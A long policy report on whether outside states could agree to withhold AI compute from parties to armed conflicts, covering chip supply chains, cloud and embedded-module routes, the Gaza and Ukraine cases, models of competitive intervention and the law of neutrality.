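# Restricting foreign supply of AI compute to the parties in armed conflicts

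## AI compute and how it reaches armed forces

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some users own the chips and keep them in their own buildings, while others rent capacity over a network. Armies use compute to search intercepted phone calls, choose targets and steer drones. Outside states have long sent weapons, money and advisers to the sides in other countries' wars, and their aid can now include compute. The parties to a conflict are the governments, rebel forces and other armed factions fighting in it. A supplier state is an outside state that gives a party military aid or compute, or lets its companies do so.

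Compute is easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical goods that a seller can keep from a buyer. A few companies also dominate several steps in making chips.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor designed for AI calculations. It does the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, while an ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI chips are faster and more efficient at AI calculations but slower and less efficient at other work. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which developed from the company's graphics chips. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000,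 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Researchers often measure compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match a given capacity.

A model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, a developer runs data through it, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. For a leading model this takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the longest training runs at more than 100 days. To run a trained model, a computer keeps the numbers fixed and puts a new input through them to get an answer, such as a transcript, a translation or a box around a vehicle in a photograph. One answer takes very little computation, but millions of them add up.

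An army seldom has to train a leading model. It can pay for access to a finished one, or download one of the many that developers publish as "open weights", and then perhaps adapt it with military data. A state that withholds compute from a party to a conflict therefore mostly limits how much that party can run and adapt models, which takes far less hardware than training a leading one from scratch.

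### Which states hold the supply chain

Designers of AI chips include the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most designers own no factory and send their plans to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking for all types of chips reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese firm, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

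TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, its most expensive component. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung held 50% and 33% of the market for this memory, and the American company Micron held 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

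The finished chips go into data centres, most of which are also American. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

On these figures, the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could decide who gets AI chips, though China has a smaller supply chain of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

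That concentration helps less in restricting supply than it appears to, because any state or company that already owns a data centre can lend capacity to a party to a war, whether or not it can make chips. The amount a warring party would need is also small relative to the world's stock, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A thousandth of that, about 17,000, would be a great deal of compute for most armies. Huawei's output may be too small to keep China level with the United States but still ample for a client in a civil war. These estimates of quantity are inferences from the market figures, and nobody appears to have measured what a warring party would need in total.

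### Four routes to a party in a war

The simplest route is to ship chips and servers to the buyer, who controls them from then on. The governments of states that make or re-export the hardware can refuse a licence, customs officers can stop a shipment, and the manufacturer can decline the order. Any of these steps blocks the next shipment at once but does not affect machines already in place. An embargo on shipments would therefore take years to have its full effect, because old chips stay useful for a long time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and chips can do less demanding work for longer.

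Some compute would also get past the restrictions through diversion, in which an approved buyer passes goods to a barred one. Diversion to China has been heavy. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute there. Most parties to a war are far smaller and poorer buyers than China, so these figures don't indicate how much they would obtain, but the same smuggling techniques would presumably work for them.

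Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, so only data crosses the border. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips differ from missiles because users do not need them on site and can connect from anywhere. This route is the easiest to cut. The company that runs the data centre can close an account within hours, and the government of its home state, or of the state where the data centre is located, can order it to. Identifying the customer takes longer, because an army can rent through a ministry, a contractor or a front company, and the provider may see only a paying account.

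A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the customer sends requests and receives answers without renting any chips. The provider can block an account as quickly as a company that rents out chips can, and it may also be able to see the customer's requests. Responsibility can be split between companies. The Associated Press (AP) obtained documents showing that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, according to the AP text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI said that it had no partnership with that military. Either company could have stopped the service. A customer that loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one if it has chips to run it on.

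The fourth route bypasses data centres. Drones and missiles can carry small processors that run a model on board. The usual example is Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor who broke American export controls. They still reach Russia. According to TechSpot, smugglers relabel the hardware as consumer products and ship it in small lots through front firms in Turkey, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China, and American investigators estimate that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware got through in 2023. That sum would have bought 500 H100 data-centre chips at their launch price, or tens of thousands of modules at a few hundred dollars each, enough for a large fleet of drones. Manufacturers, distributors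 and customs services can each make the trade slower and more expensive, but only over months, and nobody can recall a module once it is inside a weapon.

### Compute in Gaza and Ukraine

Gaza is the best-documented case of rented compute in a war. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive for a separate area within Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which is based on a joint investigation with the Guardian. Sources told the magazine that the unit wanted to store "a million calls an hour" from Gaza and the West Bank, more than military servers could hold. Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that the archive held more than 200 million hours of audio by July 2025.

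The war that began in October 2023 raised demand further. An AP investigation carried by The Korea Times (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The starting level for the 200-fold rise is unknown and may have been tiny, so the military's overall use of Microsoft's servers is a steadier guide. That use grew by almost two-thirds in the war's first two months, according to AP's text in the Irish Examiner, *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*. An Israeli colonel in charge of the military's information technology said that the war had strained the military's own servers and pushed it towards outside vendors.

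How directly this compute led to strikes is in dispute. About three months after AP's report, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. That September it ended the intelligence unit's access to some services, according to *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). The Israeli systems that helped pick targets, including Gospel and Lavender, are narrow military models rather than large general-purpose ones. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) classes them with intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which draws on imagery and other sensor data as well as calls. It warns that rules that apply only above a large amount of training compute miss such models.

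In the war in Ukraine, AI compute is built into weapons. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times's reconstruction, which is based on accounts from Ukrainian experts and officials who examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, and each contained a Jetson Orin module. Before launch, an operator set a course to a general target such as a petrol station. The module compared camera images with stored images of the terrain, so the drone could navigate without a satellite signal. Near the end of the flight, the drone chose its own aiming point, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object its model could recognise.

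The physical evidence is fairly good, since reporters photographed modules in two other wrecks, but the claim that no human chose the final target comes from one side of the war. Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight as early as mid-2024. In both armies, a human has usually picked the target and machine vision has tracked it over the last stretch of flight. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian cruise missile also contained a Jetson, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

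None of these accounts gives the number of chips used, but a rough estimate is possible for the intercepted calls. If one data-centre chip transcribes speech a hundred times faster than people talk (an assumed round figure), 200 million hours of audio would take two million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running for a year. At the H100's launch price, those chips would cost less than $8 million, excluding servers, storage and translation. Searching aerial images for vehicles or buildings probably takes less computing per item, since a module costing a few hundred dollars can do something similar on live video in flight. Drone guidance needs one such module per drone, plus a modest amount of training beforehand on a few larger chips. The recorded military tasks therefore range from needing a single small processor to needing a few hundred data-centre chips, while a leading developer uses a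 hundred or a thousand times more to train one model.

### The wars and the question

In an international war, states fight each other, as in Ukraine. In a civil war, a government fights armed groups inside its own territory, or such groups fight one another, as in Sudan today. Outsiders often get involved in civil wars, and when different outside states give military aid to opposing sides at the same time, scholars call this competitive intervention.

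The four routes also differ in how well they suit governments and rebels. A recognised government can sign a cloud contract, import servers openly and house them in a guarded building with steady power. A rebel force usually has to go through a front company or a foreign patron, and it may hold no territory where a data centre would be safe. Small processors, or compute that a patron runs for it abroad, suit it much better. This comparison is inferred from the circumstances of each side, since the well-documented cases, Gaza and Ukraine, both concern state armies.

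No known treaty or detailed proposal deals specifically with outside states agreeing to withhold compute from the parties to an armed conflict. Any judgment about whether states could reach such an agreement, and whether it would hold when one supplier's client began to lose, has to draw on past attempts by rival suppliers to stop sending weapons and on how well states can control chips and rented computing capacity today.

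## How rival suppliers prolong a war, and why each keeps supplying

Civil wars tend to last longer when outside states arm both sides, a pattern called competitive intervention. Noel Anderson explains why in his doctoral thesis, *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars* (Anderson, 2016), and in a later book, *Wars Without End*. The aid he studied includes weapons, money, training, intelligence and troops. Nobody appears to have measured how AI compute affects the length of a war, so any claim about its effect has to be inferred from these older kinds of aid.

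About three-quarters of civil conflicts between 1946 and 2009 drew some form of foreign military aid, a finding of Anderson's that Lacina (2025) reports in her review of *Wars Without End*. Competitive intervention, in which foreign states aid opposite sides, occurred in about 40% of civil wars during the Cold War and about 20% after 1990. The United States and the Soviet Union aided opposite sides in 11% of the Cold War cases, so most of the competition involved other states. Anderson said in *Competitive Intervention, Proxy War, and Military Assistance* (Irregular Warfare Podcast, 2026) that weapons or ammunition went to about 60% of civil wars and foreign troops to only about 15%. Most suppliers already help from a distance, as they would by renting out compute.

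### How aid to both sides blocks an ending

Civil wars are hard to settle. *Civil War Termination* (2013) cites an estimate that two-thirds of civil wars end in victory for one side, while two-thirds of wars between states end in negotiation. Talks in civil wars often break down over disarmament, merging the armies or sharing power. A side that has given up its weapons can no longer make the other keep its promises, so both have a reason to fight for complete control.

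Aid to both sides makes victory harder because each supplier can cancel out the advantages of the other's client. For example, governments usually control the air, and a supplier can offset that by giving the rebels anti-aircraft missiles. Anderson claims only that each supplier tends to send what its client needs against the opponent's strengths, not that the two send equal amounts. When neither army has a clear advantage, the result depends more on morale and endurance.

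Foreign aid also makes settlement less attractive. A side that fights at a foreign state's expense saves less money by ending the war early than one that pays for its own war, so it can afford to wait for better terms. Much of the aid is secret, so each side is unsure of the other's strength, and both can more easily believe that they will be in a better position next year.

Some kinds of aid create more of this uncertainty than others. *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed 2017) finds that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and guns, which they could put to many uses. Other kinds of support had no such effect or made wars more likely to end. The paper argues that a government facing rebels with foreign money can't tell how much fighting power the money will buy, so it keeps fighting rather than offer terms that may prove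 too generous. Rented compute is probably closer to money in this respect, since the same account can transcribe phone calls one month and train a drone's vision model the next, and the enemy can't see either use.

Anderson argues that a supplier doesn't send enough for its client to win because the other supplier would respond. The rival might match the increase, leaving both spending more with no advantage, or it might go further and retaliate, which could eventually lead to war between the suppliers. To avoid that, they settle on unofficial limits, such as which weapons to send or where their soldiers may go. These limits also rule out the aid that might have ended the clients' war. As Anderson told U of T Mississauga's *Conflict Management*, "Not losing becomes more important than winning," and each supplier ends up giving enough to prevent defeat but too little to bring victory.

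Fear of escalation would probably restrain suppliers of compute much less than suppliers of troops. On the same podcast, Wayne Eyre, Canada's former chief of the defence staff, said the risk of escalation grows when a supplier has a larger presence, acts more openly or is closer to the fighting. A supplier can provide compute from a data centre in its own country without sending anyone to the war zone, and the data centre's owner can easily deny knowing who the customer is. If two rivals stop at the same limit on missiles or troops, either could still add compute without much fear of a direct clash.

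### Angola and Afghanistan

Angola is one of Anderson's two main cases. After Portugal's colonial empire collapsed, three independence movements signed the Alvor Accords with Portugal, according to Tufts University's *Angola*. The agreement failed within months, and the movements fought one another for control of the new state. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the MPLA, which formed the government, while South Africa and the United States backed its rival UNITA.

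Cuba at one point had 55,000 soldiers in Angola, facing thousands of South Africans, yet the intervening states tried to avoid some of each other's people. Soviet advisers travelled a few kilometres behind MPLA units, and South African commanders took care not to hit them. South African forces sometimes fired leaflets before an attack to warn the Soviets that the target was the Angolans. Anderson chose Angola as a hard test of his theory because restraint seems unlikely in a war that destroyed much of a country.

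The aid also changed how the two sides fought. According to *Foreign intervention and warfare in civil wars* (2011), foreign help altered the balance of military capabilities in Angola, and that balance determined whether the war was conventional, guerrilla or irregular. A party that receives armour and training can hold a front line, but it may have to go back to raids and ambushes if it loses its supplies.

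In Afghanistan, Anderson's other case, the United States supplied the mujahideen, who were fighting the Soviet-backed government and Soviet troops. At first Washington sent only weapons that the mujahideen could plausibly have captured on the battlefield. The Stinger, an American shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, did not meet that condition, and American agencies argued intensely over whether to send it. In Anderson's account, its supporters won because officials in Washington and Pakistan increasingly feared that the mujahideen would lose to Soviet air power. Even then, the United States limited the number of missiles and sent an early version that Soviet forces could counter fairly easily.

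The decision on the Stinger matters for any agreement to withhold compute, because it shows that a supplier abandoned a limit when its client was in danger of defeat. But these two cases may be a poor guide to wars in which the suppliers are regional powers. Lacina points out that the danger of escalation in both ultimately came from tension between Washington and Moscow, which had nuclear weapons. Suppliers with less to fear from each other might accept fewer limits and try harder to win. She thinks the theory should treat the risk of escalation as varying from war to war.

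### How much longer the wars last

Anderson's thesis combines the case studies with a statistical analysis of all civil wars fought between 1975 and 2009. He finds that competitive intervention is associated with a 50% lower hazard, which is the chance that a war still under way will end in a given period, such as a year. A war with a constant 20% chance of ending each year would last five years on average, and halving that chance to 10% would double the average to ten. He reports that the pattern holds during and after the Cold War, and for both great powers and smaller states.

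Earlier researchers found much the same. Regan (2002), in *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts*, examined 150 conflicts from 1945 to 1999, 101 of which had outside interventions. Regan found that intervention tended to prolong conflicts, although it should have shortened them if states intervened to manage them. Balch-Lindsay and Enterline, in *Killing Time* (2000), studied civil wars from 1820 to 1992 and found that the very long ones were those in which outside states had divided their interventions evenly between the two sides.

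A later working paper, *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (Han and Keskin, 2025), compares wars in which both sides received aid. It counts the pairs of states that back opposite sides, so a war in which two states support the government and three support the rebels has six pairs. In wars from 1975 to 2017, each additional pair lowered the hazard of the war ending by about 10.5% in the main model. A pair of established rivals, meaning states with a history of hostility towards each other, lowered it by 29%. The paper's introduction gives these figures as 7% and 31%, but rival pairs still have the larger effect. Han and Keskin argue that rivals are especially likely to exaggerate or hide their support and to doubt each other's promises. Trust is therefore least likely between the states whose restraint would do the most to shorten a war.

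Some wars with aid to both sides end quickly. Han and Keskin cite the Republic of the Congo in 1997, where Angola supported the rebels of Denis Sassou-Nguesso, and President Pascal Lissouba relied on France and several neighbouring states. The war ended in less than a year once foreign backers became directly involved. Sierra Leone's war ended within a few years, although neighbouring states helped opposite sides. The Congo case fits Anderson's theory reasonably well, because a war can end quickly if one outside state is willing to go further than its competitors.

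Other studies also find conditions under which intervention shortens wars. *On the Duration of Civil War* associates shorter conflicts with external military intervention on the rebels' side and with falling prices for the country's main export commodities. *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars* reports that mediation greatly shortened the expected length of a war, and that economic interventions could also shorten wars once the analysis accounted for diplomacy. This qualifies Regan's earlier result, since a supplier that also mediates may offset some of the harm its aid does.

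### Whether those wars would have been long anyway

The statistics could be misleading if outside states tend to join wars that were going to be long anyway. Anderson checked for one version of this problem, in which states intervene because a war has already lasted a long time. Lacina objects that some wars may have hard-to-measure features that both attract suppliers early and make the fighting difficult to end. She doubts that statistics can fully rule this out.

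How long a war lasts also depends on factors that have little to do with foreign aid. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* finds that civil wars that begin as coups or revolutions tend to be short. Wars over land between a minority on a country's periphery and state-supported migrants last much longer, as do wars in which rebels live off contraband such as opium or diamonds. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2017) finds that irregular wars, fought largely by guerrillas, last significantly longer than other types. Angola's war continued, with interruptions, until 2002, more than a decade after the Cuban troops left, and UNITA paid for much of its later fighting with diamonds.

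An invented example illustrates how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose hard wars have a 10% chance of ending in their first year, easy wars have a 30% chance, and foreign aid makes no difference. If every war with aid to both sides were hard, and the remaining wars were half hard and half easy, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second would end in their first year. That would reproduce Anderson's 50% gap even though aid had no effect. The selection in this example is very strong, but weaker selection would produce the same gap if hard and easy wars differed more.

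Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing wars that are alike in other respects. Han and Keskin adjust for national income, population, mountains, regime type and whether the fighting is over territory, and the association remains. They do not adjust for the form of warfare. Foreign aid helped determine that form in Angola, so adjusting for it might remove part of the effect they want to measure.

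The evidence on one-sided aid also fits Anderson's theory poorly. If rivalry between suppliers is what prevents victory, a single unopposed supplier should be able to end a war quickly. Yet Lacina notes that wars without foreign intervention end earliest in Anderson's data, though the difference between them and wars with aid to one side is not statistically significant. Han and Keskin's estimates for one-sided aid are also too small to distinguish from zero.

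One possible reason is that the data omit the clearest successes of one-sided aid. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, argues that the prospect of outside intervention can keep a war from starting. Rebels who expect a powerful state to rescue the government may not take up arms, so the data are left with cases where that prospect was too weak or uncertain to stop them.

Aid to both sides probably lengthens wars, since the case studies show how it does so and the association appears in several datasets. It probably lowers the chance of a war ending in any given period by less than the estimated half, because the most obvious selection problem inflates that estimate. Withholding compute alone would presumably shorten wars less than withholding all military aid.

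### Why each supplier spends

If two suppliers mostly cancel each other out, both would save money by stopping. A simple contest with invented numbers illustrates why they don't. Supplier A spends x on its client and supplier B spends y on the opposing side. A's client wins with probability x/(x+y), so its chance equals its share of all the aid. Victory is worth 100 to the supplier whose client wins, and defeat is worth nothing. A's expected net gain is:

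100x/(x+y) − x

A should keep adding aid until one more unit of spending brings exactly one more unit of expected gain. Differentiating with respect to x gives this condition:

100y/(x+y)² = 1

B faces the same problem, so 100x/(x+y)² = 1. Both equations hold only if x = y. Substituting x for y gives 100x/4x² = 1, so x = 25. Each supplier spends 25 and has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected net gain is 50 − 25 = 25.

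If both suppliers abstain, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the illustration assumes that each client has an even chance of winning. Each supplier then nets 50, twice as much as before, with the same odds. But if only B abstains, A can spend 1, win with certainty and net 99. Spending even less would bring its net gain closer to 100.

| | B abstains | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A nets 50, B nets 50 | A nets 0, B nets almost 100 |
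| A supplies | A nets almost 100, B nets 0 | A nets 25, B nets 25 |

A small breach quickly leads back to full competition. Solving the condition above for x shows that the best reply to a rival who spends y is to spend 10√y − y. If A cheats by spending 1, B's best reply is 9, A's next is 21, and B's next is 24.8. After a few moves, both are spending about 25 again. This resembles the action and reaction that Anderson describes, although here the suppliers stop because more aid isn't worth its price, not because they fear fighting each other.

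### When restraint can last

Suppliers may behave differently if they face each other repeatedly. Suppose the contest repeats every period, perhaps every three months, with a new prize of 100 each time. Each supplier abstains as long as the other does. If either sees the other supplying, both spend 25 in every later period.

Whether the threat works depends on how much they care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of gain that arrives a period later. It is lower when a government is impatient, and also when the contest may end before the next period. A supplier that always abstains receives 50 + 50δ + 50δ² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1−δ). A supplier that cheats gets almost 100 at once and 25 in each later period, for a total of 100 + 25δ/(1−δ). Restraint pays if:

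50/(1−δ) ≥ 100 + 25δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 50 ≥ 100 − 75δ, so δ must be at least 2/3.

Suppose that cheating goes undetected for L periods. The cheater collects almost 100 in each period before the other supplier responds, worth about 100(1−δᴸ)/(1−δ) today. After that it receives 25 per period, worth 25δᴸ/(1−δ) today. The condition becomes 50 ≥ 100 − 75δᴸ, so δᴸ must be at least 2/3 and δ at least (2/3)^(1/L).

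If a government is perfectly patient, δ is the chance that the contest continues for another period, so the contest lasts 1/(1−δ) periods on average. The results for a given δ can then be read as results for a contest of that average length.

| Periods before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Average length of contest this implies, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
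| 2 | 0.82 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 20.2 |

For an agreement to last, the suppliers have to expect the contest to continue for about two and a half to three times as long as cheating can stay hidden. If each period is three months and detection takes a year, they would need to expect more than two and a half further years of rivalry. A supplier that thinks the war is nearly over has little to lose by cheating, however reliable the inspectors are. Whether an agreement could last therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to discover secret compute, which would differ between shipped chips and rented accounts.

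A weak client makes restraint still harder to sustain. Suppose that without any aid A's client would win with probability p instead of one-half, while open competition would still leave each supplier with 25. Restraint is then worth 100p per period to A, and the same steps give δᴸ ≥ (1−p)/0.75. If p is 0.4, the required discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.80 when detection takes one period, and from 0.90 to about 0.95 when it takes four. If p falls to 0.25, restraint is worth no more to A than open competition, and no discount factor below 1 is enough. An agreement would tend to break first on the side whose client was losing, as the American limit on weapons for the mujahideen did.

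### Arms of their own, unequal stakes and other suppliers

The illustration exaggerates the reward for cheating because it assumes that foreign aid alone decides the war, whereas real armies also have their own weapons. If each side already has arms equivalent to 4 units of aid, A's client wins with probability (4+x)/(8+x+y). A lone supplier would do best to spend 12, which gives its client an 80% chance of winning and leaves the supplier with 68. In open competition, each supplier would spend 21 and net 29. The lowest discount factor that sustains restraint falls to 18/39, or about 0.46, when detection takes one period, and to about 0.82 when it takes four.

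This change favours an agreement on compute, because compute is only one of many things an army needs and a secret supply would rarely be worth nearly 100. For the same reason, the suppliers gain less from the agreement, and they could spend the money they save on missiles or drones.

The repeated contest differs from real wars in a more serious way, because it offers a new prize every period, whereas a real civil war may end for good in a single campaign. If secret aid wins the war before the other supplier notices, that supplier would have to retaliate somewhere else, for example in another war or in trade.

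Chang and Sellak's *A theory of competing interventions by external powers in intrastate conflicts* (2022) offers a more detailed model. Outside powers first choose how much aid to give. The government then decides how heavily to arm, and the rebels choose after seeing the government's decision. Aid makes arms cheaper for the side that receives it, with diminishing returns. The model includes the warring parties' own decisions and suppliers with unequal stakes, both of which the simple contest omits.

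When the two suppliers have equal stakes, they give equal amounts of aid and the fighting continues. Each side's odds of winning are the same as without aid, but both arm more heavily, a result Chang and Sellak call "socially wasteful". The rebels give up fighting only if the government's supplier has a much larger stake than the rebels' supplier. Chang and Sellak call this outcome "armed peace". If the government and the rebels value power equally, the government's supplier needs a stake more than twice as large as its rival's, and four times as large when aid is moderately effective (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1).

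Chang and Sellak's formulas can also be used to check the simple contest. With stakes of 100 for both suppliers, equal values for the warring parties and equally, moderately effective aid, each supplier gives 24 and nets 26, compared with 25 and 25 in the simple version. Both warring parties arm five times as heavily as they would without aid. If only the government's supplier gives aid, it deters the rebels by spending just 3 and nets 97. A lone supplier of the rebels nets about 75. Chang and Sellak do not study repeated contests, but putting these numbers into the earlier condition gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.66 for the government's supplier and 0.51 for the rebels'. The result of 2/3 therefore doesn't depend entirely on the simple formula, though it does depend on the stakes and on how well aid works.

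Their model identifies when rebels choose to fight but, like the simple contest, does not include how long the fighting lasts, so the "never-ending war" that Chang and Sellak describe is an interpretation. Neither model includes any benefit to a supplier from the war itself. One of the podcast's guests noted that the United States had an interest in draining Soviet resources in Afghanistan, and a supplier with that aim may prefer a long war to mutual restraint.

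Both models also assume exactly two suppliers. In Han and Keskin's data, 66 of 187 civil war episodes had foreign support for both sides, and 59 of those 66 had more than one outside supporter to a side. If A and B abstain while a third state supplies B's client, A's client faces defeat just as if B had cheated. Any state with spare data-centre capacity could be that third supplier. A has to work out where the aid came from before it can respond, and it may wrongly punish B.

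Private companies complicate restraint because they sell for profit and don't have a government's stake in who wins. Anderson's research covers states, but the podcast's host pointed to the role of Starlink, the satellite internet service, in Ukraine. A government may sincerely promise to withhold compute without knowing that a company under its jurisdiction is renting it to a party to the war. To a rival supplier, this looks the same as cheating, and it could set off the same return to open supply unless governments have a way to ask about a suspected sale before they retaliate.

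## What international law forbids suppliers to send, and whether it covers compute

International law already forbids some military aid, so an agreement to withhold compute might partly duplicate states' existing duties. The extent of the overlap depends on the kind of war, whether the supplier is a government or a company, and whether compute counts as a military good.

Three hypothetical cases can test the rules: an army receives a shipment of a thousand AI chips, rents the same number through the cloud from a data centre abroad, or pays for a hosted model that transcribes and translates intercepted calls. No court appears to have ruled on a case like these. The rules date from the age of the telegraph or deal with weapons, so applying them to compute requires inference.

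### Neutral governments in wars between states

The law of neutrality governs states that stay out of a war between other states. Its main texts are two treaties signed at The Hague in 1907. Article 6 of *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (Hague Convention XIII) forbids a neutral government from supplying a warring state, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". The convention deals with naval war, but Tang (2026) argues in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* that the rule also applies on land. The convention applies only when every warring state has joined it, so lawyers often rely instead on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

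Tang would decide what counts as war material by its effect on the fighting. She includes malware, military intelligence and AI tools that help drones find targets. Under her test, a government would breach Article 6 by giving a foreign signals-intelligence unit a thousand chips or by lending it time in a state-owned data centre.

Tang's evidence for such a wide reading is mixed. She cites Switzerland's War Material Act, but that law covers equipment designed or modified for combat and not generally used by civilians, which would exclude an ordinary data-centre chip. She also cites the long lists of contraband that France and Britain declared in 1939, but those lists set out what a warring state could seize from private traders, not what a neutral government may send. Biller and Schmitt, whom Tang answers, reject the wide reading even for malware, which they regard as a form of communication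 and not as war material.

Providing the hosted model is closer to sharing intelligence, an older kind of forbidden help. During the First World War, two Swiss colonels passed daily intelligence briefings to the Central Powers, and a Swiss military court found a breach of neutrality. A neutral government would be doing much the same if it used its own model to locate enemy units for an army. It is less clear that the government would breach neutrality if the model only translated calls that the army had intercepted itself, because the government would then be adding labour but no information.

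### Private sales and the telegraph rule

Companies sell most AI compute, and the 1907 treaties are much more lenient about private trade. Article 7 of *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), or Hague Convention V, lets a neutral government allow private sellers to export arms or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". That phrase plainly includes chips, so the government has no duty under Article 7 to stop a company from shipping them to an army at war.

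A cloud contract fits the rules less neatly, because only data leaves the country. The nearest rule is Article 8, under which a neutral state need not stop a warring state from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whoever owns them. A cloud service resembles a telegraph office fairly well in some ways. It is usually a private business that serves armies and the public with the same equipment, and a government would have to inspect an enormous amount of private traffic to separate military from civilian use.

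The analogy between data centres and cables fails because a cable only delivers the sender's message, whereas a data centre can turn a recording into a transcript or find the positions of vehicles in a photograph. Tang makes a similar distinction when she discusses Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine about Russian cyberattacks. In her view, Microsoft supplied more than communication because it analysed the data before passing on its findings, and the US government probably breached neutrality by endorsing that help. On this reasoning, a hosted model is less like a cable than a rented chip is, because the provider supplies the analysis as well as the machine.

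Governments have given little guidance. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) found that only six states had addressed neutrality in their published views on cyber law, all briefly, and found no public examples of how states apply the rules. CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence research centre, also records disagreement about how Article 8 applies to neutral networks. *Could the undersea data cable system be neutral* (McLaughlin, 2025) lists as an open problem whether carrying a warring state's traffic over undersea data cables means supplying it with a service, even though these cables are the closest modern descendants of the telegraph.

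Article 3 of Hague Convention V sets a stricter rule for installations. A warring state may not set up a wireless station or similar apparatus on neutral territory to communicate with its forces. It also may not use one that it built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages. Article 5 obliges the neutral state to prevent both. A public cloud resembles the cable in Article 8, but a data centre that an army built abroad for itself would look much more like the banned station. A separate area of its cloud that a company sets up for one army, as Microsoft did for Israel's Unit 8200, falls between the two.

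Even if a cloud service is not a cable, a private rental is still not unlawful, because Article 6 restricts governments and not companies, so someone has to show that the government took part. Tang thinks official approval can be enough, which would make an export licence for chips a form of indirect supply. Her opponents can answer that Article 7 expressly lets a neutral government allow such exports, and she accepts that licensing alone doesn't prove partiality. Her reading would also, awkwardly, make a government that reviews every chip export responsible for the sales it approves, while one that never reviews cloud contracts could say it had approved nothing.

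It would be harder to excuse a neutral government that paid for an army's cloud contract. Austria, Ireland and Malta faced a similar choice when the European Union voted to fund weapons for Ukraine. They abstained and cited their neutrality, although none of them would have shipped the weapons itself.

### Treating both sides alike

Article 9 of Hague Convention V requires a neutral state that restricts exports or communications to apply the restriction to both sides. The state must also make private owners of cables and wireless equipment treat both sides impartially. If cloud services count as cables, a neutral government could not let its companies cut off one army under a national restriction while serving the other.

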